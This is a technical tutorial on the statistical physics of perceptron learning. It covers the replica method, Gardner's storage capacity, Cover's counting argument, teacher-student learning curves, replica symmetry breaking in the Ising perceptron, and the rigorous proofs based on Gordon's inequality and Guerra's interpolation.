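Hebb's rule only shifts the Gaussian, but methods that optimise the weights also change its shape. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, study the perceptron with the widest margin, which maximises κ, the smallest value of label times field over the training set. They add one new pattern to a trained perceptron. The old weights are independent of this pattern, so its label times field, z, is Gaussian. If z is already at least κ, the weights don't need to change. Otherwise, retraining raises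 it to exactly κ. The label times field of a trained pattern is therefore distributed as max(κ, z), a Gaussian with all values below κ replaced by κ. At κ = 1, 84% of the training patterns have exactly this value.

Assuming that a perceptron's variables remain independent of the data after training leads to contradictions. Clark and Sompolinsky use this false assumption to derive two formulas for the largest number of random patterns a perceptron can fit with a given margin κ. For κ = 1, one formula gives 0.52N and the other 0.92N. The first is correct only because of a symmetry of this particular problem.

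Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, make the general point that Gaussian fields at fixed weights do not imply Gaussian fields at trained weights. For a convex loss ℓ and a quadratic penalty on the weights, the field of a training pattern tends instead to the value of h that minimises

ℓ(h) + (h − G)²/(2b),

where G is Gaussian and b is a positive constant. The minimiser is a compromise between the field the pattern would have had without being in the training set and the field the loss prefers. Squared loss just moves G part of the way towards the label, so for a given label the result is still Gaussian. Most other losses distort it.

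### How replicas avoid the problem

The replica calculation averages over the patterns before it integrates over the weights, which reverses the order in training. As in step 1 of the recipe, the P patterns contribute Aᴾ, where A (written g there) is the average of the replicas' factors exp(−β × cost) over one random pattern. The weights are integration variables that run over all their possible values whatever the patterns are, so they are fixed inside A and the central limit theorem applies. The effect of training enters afterwards through the power P, which gives more influence to weight vectors that tend to fit the data. With one student, a teacher and no errors allowed, A is 1 − ε, and Aᴾ is the factor (1 − ε)ᴾ from the count of surviving perceptrons.

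Raising A to the power P also magnifies any error in it. A relative error of c/N in A multiplies the whole power by only about e^(αc), which disappears after taking the logarithm and dividing by N. An error that does not shrink with N would change the answer, and weight vectors with a dominant entry produce such an error. These vectors are exponentially rare, since the fraction of the sphere on which a given weight carries at least half the squared norm falls off like 2^(−N/2). But they can still dominate the result if they fit the data exponentially better.

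Saeed and Montanari construct a case where the best weights give a field that is not Gaussian. The inputs are ±1, and the loss is zero when the field is 1 or −1, rises to 1 at fields of 0 and ±2, and stays at 1 beyond ±2. A perceptron that puts its entire norm on one weight always has a field of ±1, so its training loss is zero for any number of patterns. For a Gaussian field the average loss would be about 0.52. With Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance, even the best weights have a loss above some positive constant once α is large enough, so a calculation that assumes Gaussian fields would miss the one-weight solution.

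Solutions with a dominant weight almost surely do not arise in the setting Benatti and colleagues consider, where the student is drawn from the posterior, with a prior and labelling rule that match the teacher's. Given the training set, the student has the same distribution as the teacher, so averaged over training sets it is distributed like a random point on the sphere. This guarantees Gaussian fields for new patterns, though no one has yet proved the replica formula for ±1 inputs and this kind of discontinuous output.

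### Why proofs need a uniform bound

A proof that follows the trained weights directly cannot rely on the limit at each fixed weight vector. At any finite N the Gaussian approximation is better for some vectors than for others, and training may select one for which it is bad. One therefore needs a bound on the worst error over a whole set S of weight vectors:

max over w in S of |E f(w·x/√N) − E f(w·g/√N)| → 0,

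for every bounded function f of bounded slope, where g is a Gaussian pattern with the same mean and covariance as x. Saeed and Montanari call a convex, symmetric set with this property a domain of Gaussianity. For independent inputs, S can contain all vectors of length at most √N whose largest weight is below √N times some number that shrinks to zero as N grows.

For ±1 inputs and a weight vector of length √N, the Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation. The probability that the field lies below any given value differs from the Gaussian probability by at most 0.56 times the largest weight (in magnitude) divided by √N, whatever the other weights are. For 100 equal weights the bound is 0.056, and the true error is about 0.04.

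A uniform bound does not make the fields of training patterns Gaussian, and they are generally not Gaussian even for Gaussian inputs. Saeed and Montanari instead prove that the minimum training loss has the same limit for the patterns x as for the Gaussian patterns g, provided the allowed weights lie in S. They interpolate between the two data sets with the mixture x sin t + g cos t and bound the change in the minimum loss as t varies.

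The restriction to S is sometimes unnecessary. When there is no penalty on the weights and the number of features exceeds the number of patterns by a fixed factor, infinitely many weight vectors produce the same fields on the whole training set. If one of them fits best and has moderate length, the shortest does too. Saeed and Montanari show that, for suitable inputs, this shortest vector has no dominant weight.

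### Correlated inputs

If the inputs have covariance matrix C, the fields have covariance (1/N) Σ_ij w_iᵃ C_ij w_jᵇ, which replaces the ordinary overlap. If x = C^(1/2)u, where u has independent entries, the field of w on x equals the field of C^(1/2)w on u. The condition that no entry dominates then applies to C^(1/2)w instead of w.

The field can therefore be non-Gaussian even when the weights are equal. Suppose 100 inputs share a random sign that gives every pair a correlation of 0.01. With equal weights, the shared sign contributes ±1 to the field, which adds as much variance as all the independent parts together. After the field is rescaled to variance 1, its fourth cumulant is again about −0.5. Features computed by hidden units are also correlated, and theorists treat them with Gaussian equivalence or the Breuer-Major theorem, a central limit theorem for nonlinear functions of correlated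 Gaussian variables.

The field of a new pattern also varies randomly with the training set. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, split the trained weights into their mean over training sets and a fluctuation. The field is then the new pattern's projection on the mean weights plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian only if that projection is. Their argument assumes that the trained weights behave like a Gaussian vector. The Gaussian prediction of the error can be accurate even when the field is not Gaussian. In an experiment with 30 two-peaked inputs and 50 patterns, the prediction worked for squared loss but failed once they mixed in absolute error.

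*An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (Zhang, Louart and colleagues, 2026) proves the Gaussian noise part for a class of smooth convex losses. The proof holds the new pattern fixed and varies the training set, and the approximation error vanishes on average over new patterns. The result covers the Lasso, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that sets many weights exactly to zero. The inputs may be dependent and non-Gaussian, but they must satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function of a pattern by a constant times its mean squared slope. This rules out ±1 inputs, because a smooth function can be flat at both −1 and +1 and still take different values there.

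## How do the two tools give the storage capacity of a perceptron?

Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random patterns a perceptron can classify correctly if its weights can be chosen freely. The question came from memory networks. A Hopfield-type network stores a pattern as a stable memory if every neuron computes its own value correctly from the others. Gabrié and colleagues point out that each of these conditions involves only one neuron's incoming weights. Finding the best possible memory network therefore splits into N separate perceptron problems, one per neuron. Gardner measured the size of the set of all weight vectors that classify the patterns correctly, rather than studying a particular learning rule, and found the number of patterns at which this set vanishes.

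### The volume of solutions

Let the P patterns have random entries of ±1, and let a fair coin decide each label y = ±1. The weight vector w has length √N. It stores a pattern x with margin κ ≥ 0 if

y·(w·x)/√N ≥ κ.

Geometrically, every pattern must lie on the correct side of the plane perpendicular to w, at least κ away from it. This margin protects against noise. Suppose a stored pattern has a margin of exactly 1 and we flip 5% of its entries at random. The product of its label and field becomes Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44, so the perceptron misclassifies the pattern about 2% of the time. With a margin of 0.5, it misclassifies the pattern about 15% of the time.

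Gardner's volume V is the fraction of the sphere whose weight vectors satisfy all P conditions:

V = ∫ dμ(w) Π_μ Θ(y^μ (w·x^μ)/√N − κ).

Here dμ is the uniform probability measure on the sphere, and Θ equals 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. V is also a partition function at infinite β, where the cost is the number of violated conditions.

Finding the capacity requires the typical volume, which calls for the quenched average E[ln V] and therefore the replica method. The average of V cannot locate the capacity. At κ = 0, almost every weight vector produces exactly one labelling of the P patterns, so the volumes for all 2ᴾ labellings add up to 1 and their average is 2⁻ᴾ. This average is positive at every α, even when hardly any labelling has a solution.

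Once P exceeds N, some training sets have no solution, and ln V is minus infinity for them. These sets are exponentially rare below capacity, and the calculation ignores them because it takes N → ∞ before n → 0.

### Averaging over patterns

Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, begin by multiplying each pattern by its label. The product yx is again a random vector of ±1 entries, so the labels drop out. With n replicas w¹, …, wⁿ, all P patterns contribute the same factor:

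E[Vⁿ] = ∫ dμ(w¹)⋯dμ(wⁿ) Aᴾ,

where A is the probability that the n local fields h₁, …, hₙ of one random pattern all exceed κ. The central limit theorem makes these fields jointly Gaussian, with the overlaps q_ab as covariances. Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, starts from Gaussian patterns instead, for which this step is exact. Either way, A now depends on the nN weights only through the overlap matrix q.

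It remains to count how many sets of weight vectors share a given overlap matrix. Two random vectors on the sphere have overlap q with a probability density proportional to (1 − q²)^((N−3)/2). At N = 100, an overlap of 0.5 is about a million times less likely than an overlap of 0. For n vectors the density is proportional to (det q)^((N−n−1)/2), and for large N the integral over the weights becomes

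E[Vⁿ] ≈ ∫ dq exp{N [½ ln det q + α ln A(q)]}.

The first term is the entropy, which favours replicas at right angles to one another. The second comes from the patterns and favours replicas that agree.

Now assume replica symmetry, so that all the off-diagonal entries of the matrix equal a single number q. The matrix then has one eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)q and n − 1 eigenvalues 1 − q. Half the logarithm of its determinant is

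½ [n ln(1 − q) + ln(1 + nq/(1 − q))],

which for small n becomes n times ½[ln(1 − q) + q/(1 − q)].

### Separating the replicas

The fields of different replicas are still correlated, so A does not yet factorise. Under replica symmetry their characteristic function is

exp{−½(1 − q) Σ_a k_a² − ½q (Σ_a k_a)²}.

Only the last term couples the replicas, and it is the square of a sum. The imaginary version of the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation turns it into

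exp{−½q (Σ_a k_a)²} = ∫ Dt exp(i√q·t Σ_a k_a),

where ∫Dt denotes the average over a Gaussian variable t with mean 0 and variance 1. At fixed t, each replica now contributes its own factor exp(i√q·t·k_a − ½(1 − q)k_a²). This is the characteristic function of a Gaussian with mean √q·t and variance 1 − q, so

h_a = √q·t + √(1 − q)·z_a,

with independent Gaussian variables z_a. The auxiliary field t is the part of the response to a pattern that all solutions share, and z_a is the part peculiar to replica a. One can check the covariances directly: two different fields have only t in common, which gives q, and each field has variance q + (1 − q) = 1.

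Let H(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. At fixed t each replica satisfies its condition with probability H((κ − √q·t)/√(1 − q)), independently of the others. Replacing t by −t does not change a Gaussian average, so

A = ∫ Dt [H((κ + √q·t)/√(1 − q))]ⁿ.

The number of replicas has become an ordinary exponent, and one can let it go to zero. Since Hⁿ ≈ 1 + n ln H, the logarithm of A is approximately n ∫Dt ln H. Dividing the whole exponent by n gives the typical volume per weight, (1/N) E[ln V], as the stationary value of

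f(q) = α ∫ Dt ln H((κ + √q·t)/√(1 − q)) + ½[ln(1 − q) + q/(1 − q)].

Zhong obtains the entropy term by a longer route that uses the transformation a second time. Delta functions fix the overlaps, and their conjugate variables give each weight a separate exponent, which contains the square of the sum of the weight's n copies. The transformation replaces this square with a term linear in the sum by introducing a Gaussian variable for each weight. At the saddle point, the copies of a weight have the same structure as the fields: a shared part of variance q plus independent parts of variance 1 − q.

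### The solutions close in on each other

The value of q that makes f stationary is the typical overlap of two weight vectors picked at random from the solutions. The saddle-point method usually looks for a maximum, but f has a minimum at this q because the number of pairs among n replicas, n(n − 1)/2, is negative when n is between 0 and 1.

At κ = 0 the stationarity condition, which Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, derives in a slightly different form, is

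q/(1 − q) = α ∫ Dt [exp(−Qt²/2) / (√(2π) H(√Q·t))]², with Q = q/(1 − q).

With few patterns, the overlap q is about 2α/π, so two solutions are nearly at right angles. Solving the equation numerically gives q = 0.5 at α ≈ 0.84 and q = 0.9 at α ≈ 1.70. The set of solutions shrinks as the number of patterns grows, and the capacity α_c is the value of α at which q reaches 1.

Near this point the argument of H is very large in magnitude because of the small denominator √(1 − q). For t < −κ it is large and negative, H is practically 1 and its logarithm vanishes. For t > −κ it is large and positive, and ln H(u) ≈ −u²/2. To leading order

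f ≈ [1/(2(1 − q))] · {1 − α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (κ + t)²}.

The 1 in the braces comes from the entropy, and the integral comes from the patterns. Once the logarithmic terms in f are included, a stationary point close to q = 1 exists only while the braces are positive. They reach zero at the capacity, which gives Gardner's formula:

1/α_c = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (κ + t)².

At κ = 0, the logarithmic terms also give 1 − q ≈ (2 − α)/4 just below the capacity. The logarithm of the volume per weight then falls like ln(2 − α), which agrees with Gabrié and colleagues' report that it goes to minus infinity at α = 2.

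The integral equals (1 + κ²)(1 − H(κ)) + κ·exp(−κ²/2)/√(2π), which is easy to evaluate:

| Margin κ | Capacity α_c | Patterns exactly at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 98% |

A perceptron with 1,000 weights can therefore store about 2,000 random patterns with no margin, but only about 520 with a margin of 1. The last column gives the fraction of patterns whose label times field, z, is below κ before training, so that training raises it to κ, as in Clark and Sompolinsky's argument. With z = −t, the integral in Gardner's formula is the average squared size of these shifts. The perceptron reaches its capacity when the squared shifts of all the patterns sum to N. At κ = 0, half of the 2N patterns need a shift, so training places N of them on the boundary between the classes, about as many as are needed to determine a direction in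 N dimensions.

### Changing the weights or the output

Weights and patterns enter f through separate terms, so one can change either without recalculating the other term. Zhong requires the weights to follow a prescribed distribution with mean square 1, as a model of real synapses. This changes only the entropy term and multiplies Gardner's capacity by the square of a correlation coefficient. One finds the coefficient by sorting the prescribed weights and an equal number of standard Gaussian weights from lowest to highest, pairing them in order, and averaging the products of the pairs. Standard Gaussian weights give 1, because the best weight vectors are already Gaussian when the distribution is unconstrained. If the weights must be Gaussian with mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 and the capacity at zero margin drops from 2 to 0.5. The formula assumes replica symmetry,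 which fails for distributions very close to weights of ±1, where the true capacity is about 0.83.

Benatti and colleagues (2025) change the pattern term but not the entropy term by using a neuron with the periodic output sign(sin λh). A pattern on the wrong side of one boundary then often has another boundary nearby, so a smaller shift is enough to classify it correctly. The capacity is at least 2 and grows without limit as the frequency λ increases.

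### Cover's count of separable labellings

Thomas Cover had obtained the value 2 in 1965 by counting. He considered P points in N dimensions in general position, which means that no N of them lie in a common plane through the origin. C(P, N) is the number of the 2ᴾ labellings that some plane through the origin can separate.

Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if a separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Such a plane contains the direction of the new point, so one can project the old points along that direction and separate them in N − 1 dimensions. This gives

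C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1),

the rule of Pascal's triangle. Starting from C(1, N) = 2, it leads to the formula that Chung quotes:

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1.

In two dimensions the formula gives 2P separable labellings of P points. That is all four labellings of two points, six of the eight labellings of three points, and half of the sixteen labellings of four points.

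Dividing C(P, N) by 2ᴾ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 for P ≤ N and exactly ½ at P = 2N for every N. The transition around P = 2N sharpens as N grows, because the relative fluctuations in the number of heads shrink. At N = 100, the probability falls from 93% at α = 1.8 to 9% at α = 2.2. At N = 1,000, it falls from about 99.9999% to about 0.001% over the same range.

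The agreement at α = 2 is a strong check on Gardner's calculation, since Cover's argument uses no replicas, Gaussian fields or limit n → 0. Cover's argument is also more general in that the points can have any distribution, as long as they are in general position. But it only shows whether a solution exists, and does not give the volume of solutions or their overlap. It cannot include a margin either, because the capacity at a given margin depends on the statistics of the inputs, as Chung notes, and Cover's count is the same for all points in general position.

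### Replacing random labels by a teacher's

Random labels test memory because they follow no rule that the perceptron could learn. We can study learning by having a teacher perceptron with random weights w* supply the labels, y = sign(w*·x/√N). A solution then exists at every α, because the teacher's weights classify every pattern correctly. The quantity of interest becomes the overlap R between the teacher's and student's weights.

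At κ = 0, taking the labels from a random teacher adds one replica to the calculation. The teacher produces a given labelling with probability V, because the volume V is the fraction of weight vectors that produce that labelling. Averaging Vⁿ over teachers therefore gives the sum of V·Vⁿ over all labellings. The extra factor of V makes the teacher equivalent to another copy of the student, replica 0, so one copy remains as n → 0 instead of none.

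In their 2026 paper, Benatti and colleagues carry out the calculation in this form. The teacher's field h₀ has covariance R with every student's field, and two students' fields have covariance q as before. The students share more than their relation to the teacher explains, so some coupling is left over even at fixed h₀. A Hubbard-Stratonovich field removes it, and after a rotation of the Gaussian variables a single field t again suffices:

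h_a = √q·t + √(1 − q)·z_a,

h₀ = (R/√q)·t + √(1 − R²/q)·y₀,

with y₀ another independent Gaussian variable. At fixed t, the teacher and all the students are independent. The same steps as before lead to

f(q, R) = 2α ∫ Dt H(Rt/√(q − R²)) ln H((κ + √q·t)/√(1 − q)) + ½[ln(1 − q) + (q − R²)/(1 − q)].

Setting R = 0 makes the additional factor H equal to ½ everywhere and recovers Gardner's f.

The same Gaussian fields give the test error, which is the probability that h₀ and h₁ have opposite signs. The two fields behave like the projections of a random point in a plane onto two directions separated by an angle arccos R. Their signs differ when the point lies in either of two opposite wedges, each of angle arccos R, so the test error is 2 arccos(R)/(2π) = arccos(R)/π.

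### A learning curve

Suppose the student is a random choice among all weight vectors that reproduce the training labels, with κ = 0. Given those labels, the teacher is equally likely to be any of these vectors. Two students therefore typically overlap as much as a student and the teacher, so R = q, and only one equation is left:

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) ∫ Dt exp(−Rt²/2)/H(√R·t).

The overlap starts as 2α/π and rises smoothly. Benatti and colleagues compute the resulting learning curve. For large α the error approaches 0.625/α. At α = 50 the error is about 1.2%, and multiplying it by α gives 0.6243. The table compares solutions of this equation with Hebb's rule.

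| α | Hebb's rule | Random compatible student | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 34% | 25% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

With few patterns, Hebb's rule has a lower generalization error than a student chosen at random from the weight vectors that classify the whole training set correctly, because most of those vectors overlap little with the teacher's. At α = 5 the random student has the lower error, because the error of Hebb's rule falls only as 1/√α.

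The last column gives the error when many compatible students vote on each new pattern. Student a has the field √q·t + √(1 − q)·z_a, so the vote averages out the individual parts z_a and leaves the sign of t. The correlation between t and the teacher's field is R/√q = √R, so the error drops to arccos(√R)/π.

The 1/α law can be explained by how much information each label adds. Before the teacher is known, the observed labels have probability V, so −ln V measures how much information they give about the teacher, in nats (1 nat is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits). Benatti and colleagues show that for large α this information grows like ln α per weight, so one more label adds about 1/α nats. At α = 50 that is 0.02 nats, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the first label. The student could nearly always have predicted a label that adds so little information.

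Learning a teacher's labels typically leaves a larger volume of weights than storing random labels. For small α, (1/N) E[ln V] is −α ln 2 + α²/π² with a teacher's labels and −α ln 2 − α²/π² with random ones. The patterns' planes cut the sphere of weights into cells, one for each separable labelling. A random teacher is more likely to lie in a large cell than in a small one, whereas random labels are equally likely to pick out any cell.

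### The student with the widest margin

A practical algorithm would not choose among the solutions at random. Zhong calculates the error of the student with the widest possible margin, which is unique, so q goes to 1 once more. As in the storage problem, the leading term of f must vanish:

1 − R² = 2α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt H(Rt/√(1 − R²)) (κ + t)².

The difference between the two sides must also be stationary in R, and the two conditions together determine R and κ. At α = 1 they give R ≈ 0.67 and a margin of about 0.79. The widest margin for the same number of random labels is only about 0.47, so the student can achieve a wider margin when the labels follow a rule. The test error is about 27%, compared with 34% for the random compatible student and 25% for the majority vote.

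Zhong also adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the teacher's field before taking the sign, so some labels are wrong. The student's error on these noisy labels is arccos(R/√(1 + σ²))/π. For σ = 0.5, even a student identical to the teacher gets about 15% of them wrong. The noise also makes the capacity finite again. The widest margin falls to zero at a certain α, and beyond that no student can reproduce all the training labels.

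### When more capacity delays learning

The overlap rises smoothly for the ordinary perceptron, but it can jump with a different output function. Benatti and colleagues give both teacher and student the periodic output sign(sin λh), which has a larger storage capacity than the ordinary perceptron. With R = q and λ above about 1.94, f has two maxima for some values of α, one for students nearly unrelated to the teacher and one for students close to it. At λ = 3, the second maximum becomes the higher one at α = 3.21, where the typical overlap jumps from 0.006 to 0.97 and the error drops from practically 50% to 19%. Just below that point, a typical student classifies every training pattern correctly but does practically no better than guessing on new ones.

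## Can the replica answer be trusted, and what has been proved?

Cover's count confirms Gardner's capacity only at zero margin. For other margins and other kinds of weights, the replica answer must be checked another way, because three of its steps have no general justification: extending a formula from whole numbers n to n = 0, exchanging the limits N → ∞ and n → 0, and assuming replica symmetry.

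For a perceptron of fixed size, the continuation from integer n is unique. Gardner's volume V lies between 0 and 1, so E[Vⁿ] stays bounded for every complex n with positive real part, and Carlson's theorem implies that only one such function can match the values at n = 1, 2, 3, …. The continuation can fail in the limit N → ∞, because the limiting function can have a kink at some n between 0 and 1, as in the artificial example where it occurs at n = ½.

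The exchange of limits fails for the perceptron once P exceeds N, because rare training sets have no solution and make E[ln V] equal to minus infinity at any finite N. The practical effect is small, since such training sets have a probability below 10⁻³⁷ at N = 1,000 and P = 1,500.

Replica symmetry causes most of the trouble.

### A stability test for replica symmetry

Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless devised the standard stability test in 1978, for a magnet with random interactions. The test starts from the symmetric solution, in which all pairs of replicas have overlap q, and slightly raises some overlaps and lowers others so that each replica's average overlap with the rest stays the same. The entropy term of the exponent stabilises the symmetric solution against this change, and the pattern term destabilises it. If the pattern term's effect is larger, the symmetric solution is unstable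 and cannot be the right saddle point.

For the perceptron with weights on a sphere, expanding the exponent to second order gives the condition for stability

α(1 − q)² ∫ Dt [L″(√q·t)]² < 1, with L(u) = ln H((κ + u)/√(1 − q)).

At capacity, where q → 1, L″ equals −1/(1 − q) for patterns that training has to shift to the margin and 0 for the others. The condition then requires that fewer than N patterns lie exactly at the margin.

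| Margin κ | Gardner's α_c | Patterns at the margin, divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 4.77 | 1.47 |
| −1 | 13.3 | 2.11 |

A negative margin allows the perceptron to misclassify patterns slightly. At κ = −0.5, the replica-symmetric capacity of 4.77 patterns per weight is wrong because the solution places 1.47N patterns exactly at the margin. Each of these patterns imposes one equation on the weights, and N adjustable weights can generally satisfy only about N equations.

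Convexity explains why the set of solutions can break up only when κ is negative. If two weight vectors of length √N both achieve margin κ ≥ 0, every point between them does too, but is shorter than √N. Stretching such a point back to length √N multiplies every field by a factor above 1, which can't lower the margin if it is already zero or positive. Any two solutions, unless exactly opposite, are therefore joined by a path of solutions. This argument fails for negative κ. For example, if κ = −0.5 and two solutions at right angles both give some pattern a label times field of −0.45, their midpoint gives −0.64 after stretching, which violates the condition.

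### Clusters of solutions

When the test fails, physicists let the overlap differ between pairs of replicas. In the simplest scheme, one-step replica symmetry breaking, the n replicas form groups of m. Two replicas have overlap q₁ if they are in the same group and a smaller overlap q₀ otherwise. This describes a set of solutions split into many separate clusters, where q₁ is the typical overlap within a cluster and q₀ the typical overlap between clusters. As n goes to 0, m becomes a number between 0 and 1, and 1 − m is the probability that two randomly chosen solutions share a cluster.

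The Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation now introduces a field at each level:

h = √q₀·t + √(q₁ − q₀)·u + √(1 − q₁)·z.

All solutions share t, the solutions in one cluster share u, and z is individual. Averaging over them in turn changes the pattern term to

(α/m) ∫ Dt ln ∫ Du [H((κ − √q₀·t − √(q₁ − q₀)·u)/√(1 − q₁))]ᵐ,

which reduces to Gardner's term when q₁ = q₀.

Giorgio Parisi extended the scheme to clusters within clusters, with any number of levels. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, write out this general formula for perceptrons whose weights are ±1. The standard example of a model with infinitely many levels is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick magnet, in which every pair of spins has a random Gaussian coupling. Its possible overlaps fill a whole interval at low temperature when there is no external field. Aronow and Lopatto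 (2026) use this fact to show that the variance of ln Z grows no faster than about N^(7/15). Since ln Z itself grows like N, it is self-averaging even when replica symmetry fails completely.

### The perceptron with weights of ±1

The stability test is local, so it can't detect a better solution far away. The perceptron with weights of ±1 shows how misleading a stable solution can be. Mathematicians call it the Ising perceptron, after the Ising model of a magnet, in which each spin has two states.

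Changing the weights alters only the entropy term. Under replica symmetry, the logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N, is the stationary value of

s = ∫ Dz ln[2 cosh(√q̂·z)] − ½q̂(1 − q) + α ∫ Dt ln H((κ + √q·t)/√(1 − q)),

where q̂ is the conjugate variable of q. Suppose we look for the capacity as before, by letting q go to 1. Solving for q̂ first turns the two entropy terms into 1/(π(1 − q)), compared with 1/(2(1 − q)) on the sphere. The capacity is therefore 2/π times Gardner's value, which at κ = 0 is 4/π ≈ 1.27.

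The replica-symmetric calculation gives the Ising perceptron a capacity of α = P/N = 4/π ≈ 1.27, which cannot be right. Each of the 2ᴺ weight vectors classifies P random patterns correctly with probability 2⁻ᴾ, so the expected number of solutions is 2ᴺ⁻ᴾ. For α > 1, this number tends to zero as N grows, so almost no training set has a solution. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) shows that the replica-symmetric equations have exactly one solution for α below 4/π and none above it.

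In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard proposed a different criterion, which takes the capacity to be the α at which the entropy s reaches zero. The number of solutions is a whole number, so its logarithm cannot be negative if there is at least one solution. The symmetric formula gives s ≈ 0.31 at α = 0.5, zero at α ≈ 0.833, and negative values beyond that.

The one-step formula supports this choice. As q₁ goes to 1, each cluster shrinks to a single weight vector, and the formula of Franchini and colleagues reduces to s/m, with m²q̂₀ in place of q̂, where q̂₀ is the conjugate variable of q₀. At m = 1 this is the symmetric result, so the symmetric entropy is correct even though the typical solutions are isolated points. A stationary value with m below 1 requires the derivative of s/m with respect to m to be zero, which implies s = 0. The stability test does not detect any of this. For ±1 weights,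 the average of 1/cosh⁴(√q̂·z) replaces (1 − q)² in the stability condition, and at α = 0.833 the left-hand side is only about 0.54.

The solutions also disappear differently from those on the sphere. They become rarer until none is left, without the set contracting to a point. At the capacity, q is about 0.56, so two typical solutions still disagree on about 22% of their weights.

### Why counting solutions is not enough

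The obvious way to prove the result is to compute the first two moments of Z, the number of solutions. The mean, E[Z], gives an upper bound on the capacity. A lower bound also requires E[Z²]. If E[Z²]/E[Z]² stays bounded, a solution exists with a probability that does not vanish.

For the Ising perceptron, the first average gives only the bound α ≤ 1. At α = 0.9 and N = 1,000, the expected number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but a typical training set has none. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, attributes the discrepancy to the centre of the solution set (the average of all the solutions), which lies away from the origin and varies with the training set. Rare training sets with an unusual centre have exponentially more solutions, and they dominate both averages.

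A symmetric version of the problem, in which each pattern must satisfy |h| ≤ κ instead of h ≥ κ, confirms this explanation. If w is a solution then so is −w, so the centre of the solutions is exactly zero. Huang notes that simple averages often suffice in this case. With κ = 1, a random pattern satisfies the condition with probability 0.683, so the expected number of solutions is 2ᴺ(0.683)ᴾ. This number changes from growing with N to shrinking at α ≈ 1.82, which is the true capacity.

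Progress on the original problem was slow. In 1998 Jeong Han Kim and James Roche showed that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1, but they did not find its exact value. Huang cites a later rigorous upper bound of 0.847, close to the predicted 0.833.

### Gordon's inequality on the sphere

The replica formula on the sphere has a complete proof for all κ ≥ 0. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi gave the first proof in 2003. In *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013), Stojnic gave a shorter proof that replaces the pattern matrix with two random vectors.

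First absorb the labels into the patterns and write u = w/√N, a vector of length 1. Give each pattern a weight λ_μ ≥ 0, with the λ's also forming a vector of length 1. The perceptron can reach margin κ if and only if

min over u, max over λ of Σ_μ λ_μ(κ − x^μ·u)

is at most zero, because a violated condition lets the maximisation over λ find a positive value. The difficulty is that the random matrix ties u and λ together. For Gaussian patterns, an inequality due to Yehoram Gordon compares the expression with a simpler one:

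min over u of a·u + max over λ of Σ_μ λ_μ(κ + g_μ),

where a has N independent standard Gaussian entries and g has P. The comparison works because of the covariances. Adding one independent Gaussian to the original expression makes the variances equal. For two choices (u, λ) and (u′, λ′), the covariances of the two expressions then differ by (1 − u·u′)(1 − λ·λ′), which is never negative and vanishes when u = u′.

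The simpler problem separates into a minimum over u and a maximum over λ. The minimum is minus the length of a, or about −√N. The maximum is the length of the vector with entries max(κ + g_μ, 0), or about √(P∫Dt(κ + t)²), with the integral running from −κ to ∞. If their sum is positive, Gordon's inequality implies that the perceptron almost surely fails. For κ = 1, N = 1,000 and P = 600, the sum is about 34.0 − 31.6 = 2.4, so there is no solution. In general, the sum becomes positive at exactly Gardner's α_c.

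Stojnic uses convexity to show that solutions exist below α_c. For κ > 0 one can allow all vectors u of length at most 1, since a shorter solution can be stretched to length 1. The minimum and maximum can then be exchanged, and a second application of Gordon's inequality gives the matching bound. This argument fails for negative κ because u = 0 satisfies every condition. The first half of the proof doesn't need convexity, so Gardner's formula remains an upper bound for negative κ.

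### Interpolation between models

Another method connects the real model continuously to one in which the variables are independent. The version Francesco Guerra introduced for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick magnet multiplies the random couplings by √τ and gives each spin its own random field of standard deviation √(q(1 − τ)). This is the real magnet at τ = 1, while at τ = 0 the spins are independent, each in the Gaussian field that the symmetric replica solution assigns to it.

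Let R be the overlap of two states drawn from the Gibbs distribution. Integration by parts over the Gaussian variables gives

d/dτ of (1/N) E[ln Z] = (β²/4)[(1 − q)² − average of (R − q)²].

The last term is never positive. Dropping it and integrating from τ = 0 to τ = 1 yields

(1/N) E[ln Z] ≤ ∫ Dz ln[2 cosh(β√q·z)] + (β²/4)(1 − q)²,

for every N and every q. The right-hand side is the symmetric replica formula, so that formula is a rigorous upper bound. There are no replicas with n → 0 in the argument, and the neglected term shows what replica symmetry assumes, namely that R hardly fluctuates around q. Guerra extended the bound to Parisi's hierarchy, and Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that the best such bound is exact.

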